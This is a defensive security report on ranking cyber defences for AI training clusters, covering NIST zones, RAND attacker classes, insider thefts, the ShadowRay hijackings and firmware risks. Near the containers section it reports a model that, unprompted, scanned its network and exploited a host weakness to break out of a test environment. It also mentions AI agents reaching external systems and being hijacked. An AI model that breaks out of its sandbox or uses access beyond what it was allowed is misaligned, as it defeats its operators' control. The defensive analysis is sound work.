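# Prioritising cyber defences for frontier AI training clusters

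## What a training cluster contains and why its defences must be ranked

A training cluster is the set of accelerators, networks, storage and management systems that together train one large AI model. Accelerators are chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic for training, many operations at a time. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it. Frontier models are the most capable of their day and among the most expensive to train, so a rival company or a foreign state has good reason to want their weights.

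The operator of a cluster, meaning whoever decides on its defences, can choose from hundreds of protective measures. Many slow down training, and all take money or staff time. Prioritising them means deciding which to put in place first, in which part of the cluster, and which to postpone or go without.

### From supercomputers to AI data centres

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for federal agencies, has published a useful map of such a cluster. NIST began with scientific supercomputers, or high-performance computing (HPC) systems. *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones and describes the threats to each. A later draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234; Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), adapts a standard federal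 list of security controls to supercomputers. The draft contained 288 controls, 60 of them with guidance specific to HPC. NIST published the final version in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

Two months later, in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) applied the four-zone supercomputer map to AI facilities, noted where they differ from it, and listed threats and possible remedies. This document, SP 800-239, is an initial public draft on which NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, so its contents may change. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the personnel and the operational technology (OT), the control systems that run power and cooling, to a related effort. NIST put most of those subjects on the agenda of a July 2026 workshop, which it announced in *Securing AI Data Center*.

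### One training run through the four zones

Engineers and data enter a training cluster through the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. Engineers log in there, ideally with more than a password, and data transfer nodes, which are servers built for moving files in bulk, bring in text, images and video. If the site also serves finished models to customers, the access zone contains an AI gateway, which receives customers' requests, filters them and passes them to the right servers. A cluster used only for training doesn't need the gateway and so avoids a great deal of traffic from strangers.

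The raw data then goes to the data storage zone. Supercomputers rely on parallel file systems, which let thousands of machines read and write the same files at high speed. AI facilities have these too, but they often keep most of their raw data in object storage, a cheaper and simpler system with two basic operations, storing an object and retrieving it. Machines in the computing zone fetch the raw data, convert it into tokens (the short units of text that a language model trains on) and write the tokens back to storage.

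A scheduler assigns servers to each training job. It runs in the management zone, from which administrators configure and monitor the rest of the cluster. This zone also holds software images, user identities, network settings and logs. Administrators also reach each server through its management controller (BMC), a small computer that can control the server even when its main system is off. An intruder who takes over the management zone can therefore reach nearly every machine in the cluster. In the 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues also warned that administrator rights on one compute server may amount to administrator rights on all of them, depending on how the system is set up.

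The training itself happens in the computing zone. Each group of accelerators holds a copy of the weights, or part of one, and works through its own share of the data. From that share it calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections that would have made the model's predictions a little better. The groups then average their gradients over the network and apply the same correction everywhere. In the simplest form of training, with *N* groups, one step is

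*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*, where n = *N*,

where *w* stands for the weights, each *g* is one group's gradient and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Two security problems follow from this formula. A false gradient from one group enters the average and so reaches every copy of the weights, and if one group stops answering, the others have to wait for it.

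This exchange repeats throughout the run, so the network has to be extremely fast. Accelerators in one rack connect through links such as Nvidia's NVLink, and racks connect through networks such as InfiniBand. To save time, machines write directly into each other's memory, which can bypass the core of the operating system and the protections it would normally apply.

The cluster periodically writes a checkpoint to the storage zone. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and training state, from which the run can resume. Operators need these copies because hardware fails often at this scale. Guo and Tomlinson describe daily and sometimes hourly failures, and a single failed server can halt a run of several weeks. When training ends, the final weights move from the storage zone to the servers that will run the model, which may be at another site.

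Checkpoints are also the part of a training cluster that security guidance inherited from supercomputing fits worst. In the 2025 draft of the overlay, Guo and colleagues explain that a supercomputing centre may skip full backups because intermediate results change often and "have little innate value". That is fair for a half-finished climate simulation, but a checkpoint from the last week of a training run, though also an intermediate result, is very nearly the finished model.

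### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security engineers usually sort harms by whether an attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. In a training cluster, the corresponding harms are theft, tampering and disruption.

Theft means copying the weights, a checkpoint, the training data or the code. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside such a facility. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18 and a half days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits on incoming and outgoing traffic as an option for high-security sites. However, the cap also slows legitimate transfers of weights unless the operator makes an exception, which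 an attacker might also find.

Tampering means changing the data, code or weights to make the model worse or give it behaviour the attacker wants. It can be hard to distinguish from accidental faults. Defective chips sometimes return wrong answers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption, so a strange result during a run does not prove that anyone interfered.

Disruption means stopping or slowing the run. An attacker can do this from inside the cluster, by crashing servers or deleting checkpoints, or from outside the four zones, by attacking the power or cooling. If the operator has a sound checkpoint, it loses the work done since that checkpoint was saved and the time spent on repairs, whereas it cannot take back stolen weights.

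A defence against one harm can make another worse. Keeping extra copies of each checkpoint at a second location protects well against disruption, but it gives a thief another place to steal them from.

To compare such cases, risk analysts use four words. A threat is a person or event that could do harm, such as a criminal group with a stolen password. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat could exploit, such as a login that asks for nothing more than the password. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs in a given period, and impact is the size of the damage if it does. The simplest measure of risk multiplies the last two:

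risk = likelihood × impact

A hypothetical operator estimates a 1 per cent annual chance that its weights will be stolen, with damage of $2 billion, and a 60 per cent annual chance of a serious outage, with damage of $5 million. The expected annual losses are $20 million from theft and $3 million from outages, so theft ranks first. But if the true chance of theft is 0.1 per cent, its expected loss falls to $2 million and outages rank first. Most people would call both 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent "very unlikely", but the ranking depends on which is correct.

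### Who decides

Some developers own their clusters, while others rent from a cloud provider, which may itself lease space in a building owned by a third company. In that case, several parties operate the cluster, and each controls a different part of its defence. The developer decides which of its staff can read checkpoints and what code they may run. The cloud provider manages the BMCs, keeps customers separated from one another and clears GPU memory between customers. The building's owner manages the gates and, often, the cooling controls. Contracts can assign these responsibilities differently.

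Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared facilities. Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from sabotage, and the facility's operator has to guard against malicious code from its customers. A developer that rents a cluster for training is both user and model owner, so the developer and the operator each have reason to be wary of the other. One technical answer is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated while in use, so that even the facility's staff cannot read it.

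The split also distorts the ranking. If the cloud provider pays to check the firmware on every server while the developer bears most of the loss from a theft, the provider has reason to rank the check lower than the developer would. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), reads the NIST draft as describing a shared responsibility but emphasising the duties of data-centre operators more. The draft is voluntary for private companies. The firm expects that a final version could be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been, and the division of duties would then matter more in practice.

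### Why the defences compete

Most defences use the same machines as the training. Suppose a package of monitoring and encryption cuts a cluster's throughput by 3 per cent. A 90-day run would then take almost 93 days. To finish on the original date, the owner of 100,000 accelerators would have to buy about 3,100 more. The true figure depends on the tool and the workload, which is why the 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues recommends measuring how much each security tool slows the cluster before deciding whether to accept the loss.

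For some measures, the penalty is high enough that NIST's own drafters suggest alternatives. In the 2025 draft overlay, Guo and colleagues write that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer "may not be practical at this time" and suggest using private networks with no route to the outside instead. In a training cluster, this traffic includes gradients and weights, and a private network does little to protect them from an intruder who is already on it. They also consider regular malware scans of very large file systems often infeasible. Where many servers are identical, they suggest scanning one and trusting the result for the rest.

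Logging poses a similar problem. Thousands of machines working in parallel can record the same event thousands of times, and the volume can slow the system. Guo and colleagues therefore prioritise detailed logging in the management zone, followed by the access, storage and computing zones. This ranking makes sense for a supercomputer, where an administrator's account gives access to most of the system, but it is less obviously right for a training cluster. A thief who copies a checkpoint with a researcher's ordinary login may never touch the management zone, and the clearest trace of the copying would be in storage, which is only third in the ranking.

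Long jobs can also run past the deadline by which an organisation has promised to install security patches. The operator must then interrupt the run, patch without stopping it, or leave the weakness in place until the run ends. Thoroughly clearing a server between jobs, which may involve a reboot, leaves expensive accelerators idle.

Isolating a training cluster slows researchers down. Physical air-gapping, which removes the network connection, would block many remote attacks, but every new dataset and code library would then have to arrive by a slower, supervised route. Ordinary companies can permit only software from an approved list, but Guo and colleagues concede that keeping such a list may be impractical on a system whose users write and rewrite their own programs.

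Even well-funded sites run short of staff and money. Commercial security tools mostly suit single laptops and servers, so supercomputing centres often have to write their own, which can introduce new weaknesses. A full second system for emergencies is usually too expensive. AI operators also have no accepted standard to copy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that frontier developers and data-centre operators either treat their clusters like traditional data centres or improvise their own controls. Guo and Tomlinson likewise note the lack of established standards. Their draft names many threats and remedies but gives no likelihoods, costs or order of priority, so operators must work these out themselves.

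### The ranking process in five steps

Methods for ranking defences differ greatly in their mathematics, but most cover some or all of the same five steps. Protecting late checkpoints can serve as an example.

1. **Name the attackers.** The operator decides whom the cluster has to withstand. A disgruntled engineer and a foreign intelligence service may both want the checkpoint, but a defence that stops the engineer may barely delay the service.
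2. **List the routes.** A thief could log in with a stolen password through the access zone, or come in through a BMC on the management network. An operator that overlooks a route will spend nothing on closing it.
3. **Value the assets.** A checkpoint from the last week of training is worth far more to a thief than one from the first day, and may deserve stricter storage. Together with the attackers and the routes, these values make up a threat model, a written statement of what the operator is protecting, from whom, and by which routes an attack could come.
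4. **Score and choose.** The operator estimates how much each defence would reduce the risk and what it would cost in money, staff and training speed, then picks a set that fits the budget. A cap on outgoing traffic might beat a more elaborate tool simply because it works against several routes at once.
5. **Revise as the situation changes.** Halfway through the run, a vendor announces a serious flaw in the BMC firmware. The operator now has to weigh days of lost training against weeks of exposure, with no certainty about whether anyone is already inside.

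## The attackers that rankings assume

An operator rarely knows who will attack its cluster, so it plans against types of attacker. Researchers on AI security often borrow their types from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, money, time, skill and access behind them.

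### Five classes of operational capacity

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack completely at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the target | Many professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
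| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with far less skill | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access to sensitive resources | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
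| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The figures are rough ceilings, and RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum.

The scale classifies operations, so one organisation can appear in several classes. A skilled gang that sends the same malicious link to a million addresses is running an OC1 or OC2 attack. If the same gang targets one AI developer for months, the attack is OC3. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a few OC5 operations. An operator worried about a particular state therefore has to ask whether that state would use one of its few top-priority OC5 operations on the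 operator's cluster.

OC4's budget of $10 million for 100 people comes to $100,000 each for a year's work, which would hardly cover salaries. The sum looks plausible only because the state has already paid for its tools and its footholds in other people's networks. RAND warns that a state can reuse such capabilities many times, so each further attack costs it much less than the first. Defences that would cost $11 million to break from scratch are therefore not necessarily safe from OC4.

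Attackers in each class can also do everything that attackers in the classes below can. This keeps the scale simple, but an attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in another, such as a burglar who can't program, doesn't fit any class. RAND suggests that readers pick the closest class and adjust their defences where the threats they face differ from it.

### How RAND scored 38 attack vectors

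An attack vector is a distinct kind of route or technique an attacker can use. RAND listed 38, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It included a vector if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public.

RAND then estimated how likely each class is to succeed with each vector, using expert judgement rather than measurement. It interviewed 32 people: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts gave scores, commented on RAND's tentative results over several rounds, and then debated them in workshops. Most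 commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. Because some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, RAND describes each result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. RAND set aside claims that known cases contradicted.

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. These are eight of the 38 rows in RAND's table:

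| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
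| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A zero-day is a flaw that neither the software's vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed.

The full table shows how much an operator's priorities depend on the class of attacker it assumes. No vector gives an OC1 attacker a 60 per cent or greater chance of success. For OC2 there are two such vectors, unpatched software and social engineering, so an operator that plans for OC2 can begin by patching software promptly and using logins that a deceived employee can't give away. For OC3 there are 13, including zero-days, compromised suppliers, bribery and extortion, so the operator also has to check its vendors and watch for threats from its own staff. The count reaches 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5.

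For its scores, RAND assumed that the victim is an average technology company with only commonplace security. If a vector exists to defeat a particular defence, RAND assumed that the victim has that defence. The scores therefore don't describe a well-defended cluster, and an operator that already patches within hours can discount the first row.

RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained, so its scores are not the chances of a completed theft. A theft that needed three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, would succeed 34 per cent of the time. But an attacker who fails at one step can try another vector, so multiplying the scores can understate the danger.

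The score also reflects an attacker's willingness, which probably explains why military takeover, in the last row, scores only 2 for OC5. The most capable states have armies, but presumably few would risk a war for a set of weights.

The lowest score covers too wide a range for attackers who try often. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

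1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A *p* of 19 per cent and a *p* of 0.1 per cent would both score 1, but over ten attempts the first gives an 88 per cent chance of at least one success and the second about 1 per cent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since one good patch can defeat all ten, but the range is still wide. This range matters because RAND treats only scores above 1 as feasible when it assigns defences to its security levels. Candidate placement scores 1 for OC3, so a plan that stops at OC3 doesn't have to address it. If the experts had put the chance at 25 per cent, the plan would have to address candidate placement.

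The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and the two state-level classes. Defences against these are among the most expensive an operator can buy, so the scores are least reliable where a mistake would be most expensive. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, partly because many of its national security interviewees said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

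### Goal, knowledge, patience and nerve

Two attackers of the same class can call for different defences if their goals differ. RAND assumed that all of its attackers want to steal weights, and left out routes such as poisoning training data. Suppose an OC3 gang has broken into the storage zone of a training cluster. If the gang wants to sell the weights, the most urgent defence is a cap on outgoing traffic. If it wants a ransom, it may encrypt the checkpoints. The cap is useless against that, and the operator needs a copy that the intruders can't reach. If a rival has hired the gang to spoil the model, it may alter a few thousand training files. Digital signatures would then help most, because they reveal that a file has changed.

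The attacker's knowledge also affects how defences rank. An outsider who has just broken in has to search for the checkpoints, which leaves traces such as logins to servers that the stolen account has never used. Decoy files and monitoring inside the cluster therefore work well against outsiders. An engineer who wrote the checkpointing code can go straight to the right folder, so the operator needs narrower access rights or a rule that a second person must approve any bulk copy.

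Patience has a direct effect on traffic limits. The 18 and a half days that a two-terabyte theft takes under a 10-megabit cap are too long for an OC1 operation lasting several days, but not for an OC2 operation lasting several weeks. A thief with months to spare may go slower still to avoid notice. At 1 megabit per second, the copy takes 185 days. If *d* is the chance that the operator detects the traffic on any one day, the chance of detection within *t* days is

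1 − (1 − *d*)ᵗ

If *d* is 2 per cent, a thief who copies at the full 10 megabits has a 31 per cent risk of detection, and one who copies at 1 megabit has a 98 per cent risk. Slowing down tenfold lowers the thief's overall risk only if it cuts the daily chance of detection more than about tenfold. If the slower traffic blends in enough to reduce *d* to 0.1 per cent, the risk over 185 days is 17 per cent. Against such a thief, the operator should improve its monitoring of small, steady flows before it tightens the cap further.

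Some attackers, such as ransom gangs, don't mind being discovered, because they have to announce themselves to get paid. An alarm that staff read the next morning comes too late to stop them, so automatic blocking deserves priority. A foreign service that hopes to come back for next year's model wants to stay hidden, and so does a saboteur, because the operator can restore clean data and retrain once it finds the damage. Regular searches for intruders are worth more against these attackers, and fear of exposure may deter some of them. RAND's estimates for states mostly assume a foreign government that steals in secret. RAND also warns that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

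Finally, the operator has to decide whether the attacker is targeting it specifically. Opportunists try many organisations and take whichever is easiest, so ordinary measures such as patching and stronger logins deter most of them. Someone who wants frontier weights has few other targets, so being better defended than an ordinary company does little to deter them. The operator has to measure its defences against that attacker's resources rather than against other companies' security.

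### Insiders and the case of Linwei Ding

RAND put insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates because it judged that stopping either takes a comparable investment, although it admits that the measures only partly overlap. For each attack vector, RAND scored the class member best at it. The OC3 column therefore describes a nonexistent attacker who combines a ten-person gang's skill at zero-days with a senior researcher's access. An operator could buy technical tools that cover most of the column and still have nothing to stop an employee with a valid login.

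Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, was such an employee. The US Department of Justice describes the evidence at his trial in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described the data centres in which Google trains large models, including its custom chips, its network cards and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

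In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months of copying, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. As the rulings stand, they establish theft by an insider but not a state operation, so an operator that treats the case as proof of what foreign states do would misclassify it.

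Chhabria's order described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions can fit someone who kept copying for nearly a year with little skill. Ding's staff and budget would hardly have placed him above OC1, and he is in OC3 only because of his access.

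A traffic cap would have been almost no obstacle to Ding. If each of the 2,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, the whole collection came to 200 megabytes, which would take 160 seconds to upload under a cap of 10 megabits per second. For documents of this sort, an operator would do better to block uploads to personal accounts and restrict who can open the files. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. The jury rejected the argument, but the number of people with access still affects the risk of theft. Suppose one person in 10,000 with access would steal in a given year. The annual chance of at least one theft is then about 26 per cent if 3,000 people have access, and about 1 per cent if 100 do. Cutting access rights costs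 little in equipment, though it can slow research considerably.

Ding's documents have much in common with what Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Their study, also from RAND, kept the five classes word for word but drew up a new list of 44 attack vectors and consulted 20 experts. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, in which they included bribery, planted employees and staff who talk too freely at conferences or parties. They judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees.

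In the 2024 table, misconfiguration scored only 2 for OC1. The same amateur apparently has a better chance of learning a training technique than of getting closer to a set of weights, so an operator that protects both needs two sets of scores. The comparison is rough because, in the later study, the researchers converted experts' yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale. The two reports also share some authors, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

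### When AI replaces staff

AI assistance weakens an assumption behind RAND's classes, that a stronger operation needs more people and more money. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders can no longer judge an attacker's skill from the complexity of the attack. It cites two cases from 2025 that Anthropic, an AI developer, investigated. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to run a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

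If AI did 90 per cent of the work in an operation, and human labour were the only limit, ten people could do what once took 100. A team with the headcount of OC3 would then match OC4. But OC4 also has legal cover, access to intercepted communications and officers who know how to recruit an employee, and AI supplies none of these. AI seems likely to improve an attacker's digital skills much more than these other advantages.

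To test how its ranking would change if AI made attackers more capable, an operator can give an OC2 attacker the OC3 scores for software flaws, stolen credentials, weak access controls and AI-specific attacks, and leave every other score unchanged. In RAND's table, this raises the number of attack vectors with at least a 60 per cent chance of success from two to eight. Defences against zero-days, exposed passwords and flaws in machine-learning software move up the ranking, while staff vetting and physical guards stay where they were. The test may exaggerate the effect, because some OC3 scores reflect insider access, which AI can't give an outsider.

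The 2024 scores are also dated. RAND marked the five AI-specific vectors, social engineering and password cracking as likely to change very quickly, but not finding zero-days. Jackson and colleagues show that by 2025 several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had included AI-driven discovery of zero-days in the thresholds at which their own models would become dangerous. Magic included the case of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This student has the staff of OC1 and the budget of OC3, and RAND's scale has no category for that combination.

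Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks in general. They modelled nine scenarios, including ransomware from OC3 groups and the disruption of infrastructure by OC4 groups. None of the estimates came from a training cluster. For each scenario, they calculated

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

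To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They first used threat reports and past cases to set a baseline with little or no AI, and one expert reviewed each baseline. Next, they asked how each factor would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again (a Delphi study). To produce estimates on a larger scale, they also had language models simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. Finally, they combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each range so that the result reflects the uncertainty in the estimates.

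Because the factors are multiplied together, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in the total. If 20 groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the expected damage grows by 1.5⁴, or about five times, to $101 million.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled total risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than at the baseline. The estimates rose significantly again for a future AI that could reliably do every task in the two tests. AI systems have advanced since then, so the higher estimates may be more relevant in 2026. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. These findings are a reason to be cautious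 about simply moving every attacker up one class.

An operator can use the distinction between the factors even without the numbers. If AI mainly multiplies attempts, the operator gains most from defences that work on every attempt without human attention, such as automatic patching, because analysts who read alerts one by one will fall behind. If AI mainly improves the chance of success per attempt, further barriers behind the first become more valuable. The estimates don't yet show which case applies to a training cluster. The human experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. The language models often predicted smaller increases than the humans, and with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

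All of these estimates assume a human attacker, but in 2026 AI agents reached external systems while being tested, and most threat models omit this kind of attacker.

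## Routes by which a training cluster can be attacked

An attacker, whether a person or an AI agent, has to enter the cluster somewhere or cut off something the cluster needs. Guo and Tomlinson list the dangers to AI data centres under 14 headings, but these mix routes (firmware), attackers (insiders) and difficulties (the size of the facility). An employee who corrupts training data fits under at least two headings, so an operator that scored each heading separately would count that employee twice. Sorting the same dangers by point of entry removes most of the double counting and gives a list ranging from the login page to the power supply.

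### Accounts and gateways

Someone who steals a researcher's password gets that researcher's access, which often includes training code, data and checkpoints, and can copy or alter files without exploiting a software flaw. Firewalls do little to stop this because they mostly check traffic at the network's boundary. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, a design in which the system keeps checking every user, device, application and workflow, wherever a request comes from. Under zero trust, a password stolen from a data transfer server shouldn't give access to the checkpoint store.

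The claim that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after one component has been compromised is too strong. If the attacker controls the account of an engineer whose job includes copying checkpoints, the system may allow the attacker's requests because the engineer is authorised to make them.

One alleged attack came from an insider at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports that ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 for interfering with model training. The company then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging a deliberate attack on the infrastructure that trains its language models, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former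 intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the alleged tampering took place in June and July, and that ByteDance blamed it on the intern's dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Posts on Chinese social media mentioned 8,000 GPUs and losses of up to $10 million, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated". It said the tampering had affected a research project but not its commercial projects or large models. The $1.1 million is the amount ByteDance sought in court, and a company has reasons to play down a loss in public and to claim it in full in a lawsuit. The case is evidence that this kind of tampering happens, but operators can't use it to estimate the cost.

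The natural defence is to require a second person to approve changes to shared training code. Guo and Tomlinson propose human approval for critical actions, and their main example is releasing a model to users. A training cluster needs the approval earlier, when someone changes code that other people's runs depend on. If engineers make 50 such changes a day and each review takes 20 minutes, reviews take almost 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for about two engineers. Limiting the rule to code that every run loads would reduce review time and still cover the worst cases.

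Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders. An agent that runs experiments under a researcher's login can do anything the researcher can, and faster. Giving each agent its own account, with access to one project and no permission to copy checkpoints, limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake or is hijacked. Separate accounts also help investigators distinguish the agent's actions from the researcher's.

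Guo and Tomlinson name weak authentication, poor records of which interfaces exist, and bad configuration as the main vulnerabilities of the AI gateway at a site that also serves customers. Customers can also use the gateway for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to many questions and training a cheaper model to imitate them. Distillation copies some of the model's abilities without taking the weights, so better security in the storage zone doesn't prevent it. The first step towards detecting it is to log requests together with the answers.

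### Schedulers and containers

An attacker who controls the scheduler can run programs on the machines it manages. The harm may be theft, tampering or disruption, depending on the programs' permissions.

Attackers have hijacked computing clusters on a large scale through Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI and scientific workloads over many machines. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), who work for the security company Oligo Security, describe a campaign that used a known but disputed flaw in Ray to take over clusters around the world and make them spread the attack. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) dates Oligo's discovery to early November 2025. Cyber Security News reports that the attackers misused Ray's ordinary job-distribution features and mined cryptocurrency with the stolen computing time.

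The same outlet puts the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000, up from thousands when Oligo first reported attacks through this flaw in March 2024. Strangers can reach an exposed server from the internet, but it hasn't necessarily been taken over and may not belong to a large cluster.

An operator can close this route without settling the dispute about the flaw, by putting the scheduler's control interface on a private network, requiring a login and looking for unplanned jobs. An unplanned job, such as a mining program, is easier to spot in a frontier training cluster than in a university's supercomputer. A cluster in the middle of a training run has a short list of expected jobs, whereas a university may run thousands of small jobs for hundreds of users.

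Most jobs run inside a container, which packages a program with the software it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. Containers share the machine's operating system, so a flaw in that system may let a program break out of its container and reach other programs' data. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which gives stronger separation but usually makes programs run somewhat slower. Guo and Tomlinson warn that programs can break out of virtual machines too.

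A model can break out of its test environment without a human attacker, as in a case TIME described in an article on a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which consults for the US government on AI security. OpenAI was testing whether a model could retrieve a string of text from a piece of software, but a bug kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network to find out why, found a weakness in the machine it was running on, and used it to leave the test environment and fetch the text. Nobody had told it to break out. Developers often test new models on the same kind of infrastructure that trains them, so operators have reason to keep test machines on a separate network with no path to the weights.

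Patching closes many of these flaws, and delaying it has become more dangerous. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw being published and the first confirmed attack has fallen sharply since 2018. Some delays are unrelated to the length of a training run. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two weaknesses that would have allowed theft of weights. The researcher said colleagues had reported one of them on an internal channel but left it open for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. If the account is right, a deadline and a named person responsible for each reported flaw would have helped more than another scanning tool.

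### Management controllers and firmware

Firmware is the software built into a device's chips. A server has firmware in its management controller (BMC), network cards, accelerators and storage controllers. The UEFI, which starts the machine before the operating system loads, is also firmware. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, where many security tools can't inspect it. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, which is why Guo and Tomlinson rank it among the most significant threats to AI data centres.

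A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can switch the server off, change how it starts and install new firmware. Research that Guo and Tomlinson cite found weaknesses that leaked passwords, gave outsiders full remote access, or let an intruder move from the BMC into the server. An intruder who reaches the server can cause all three harms. With eight accelerators per server, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 BMCs. Operators buy servers in large identical batches, so one flaw may be present in thousands of BMCs.

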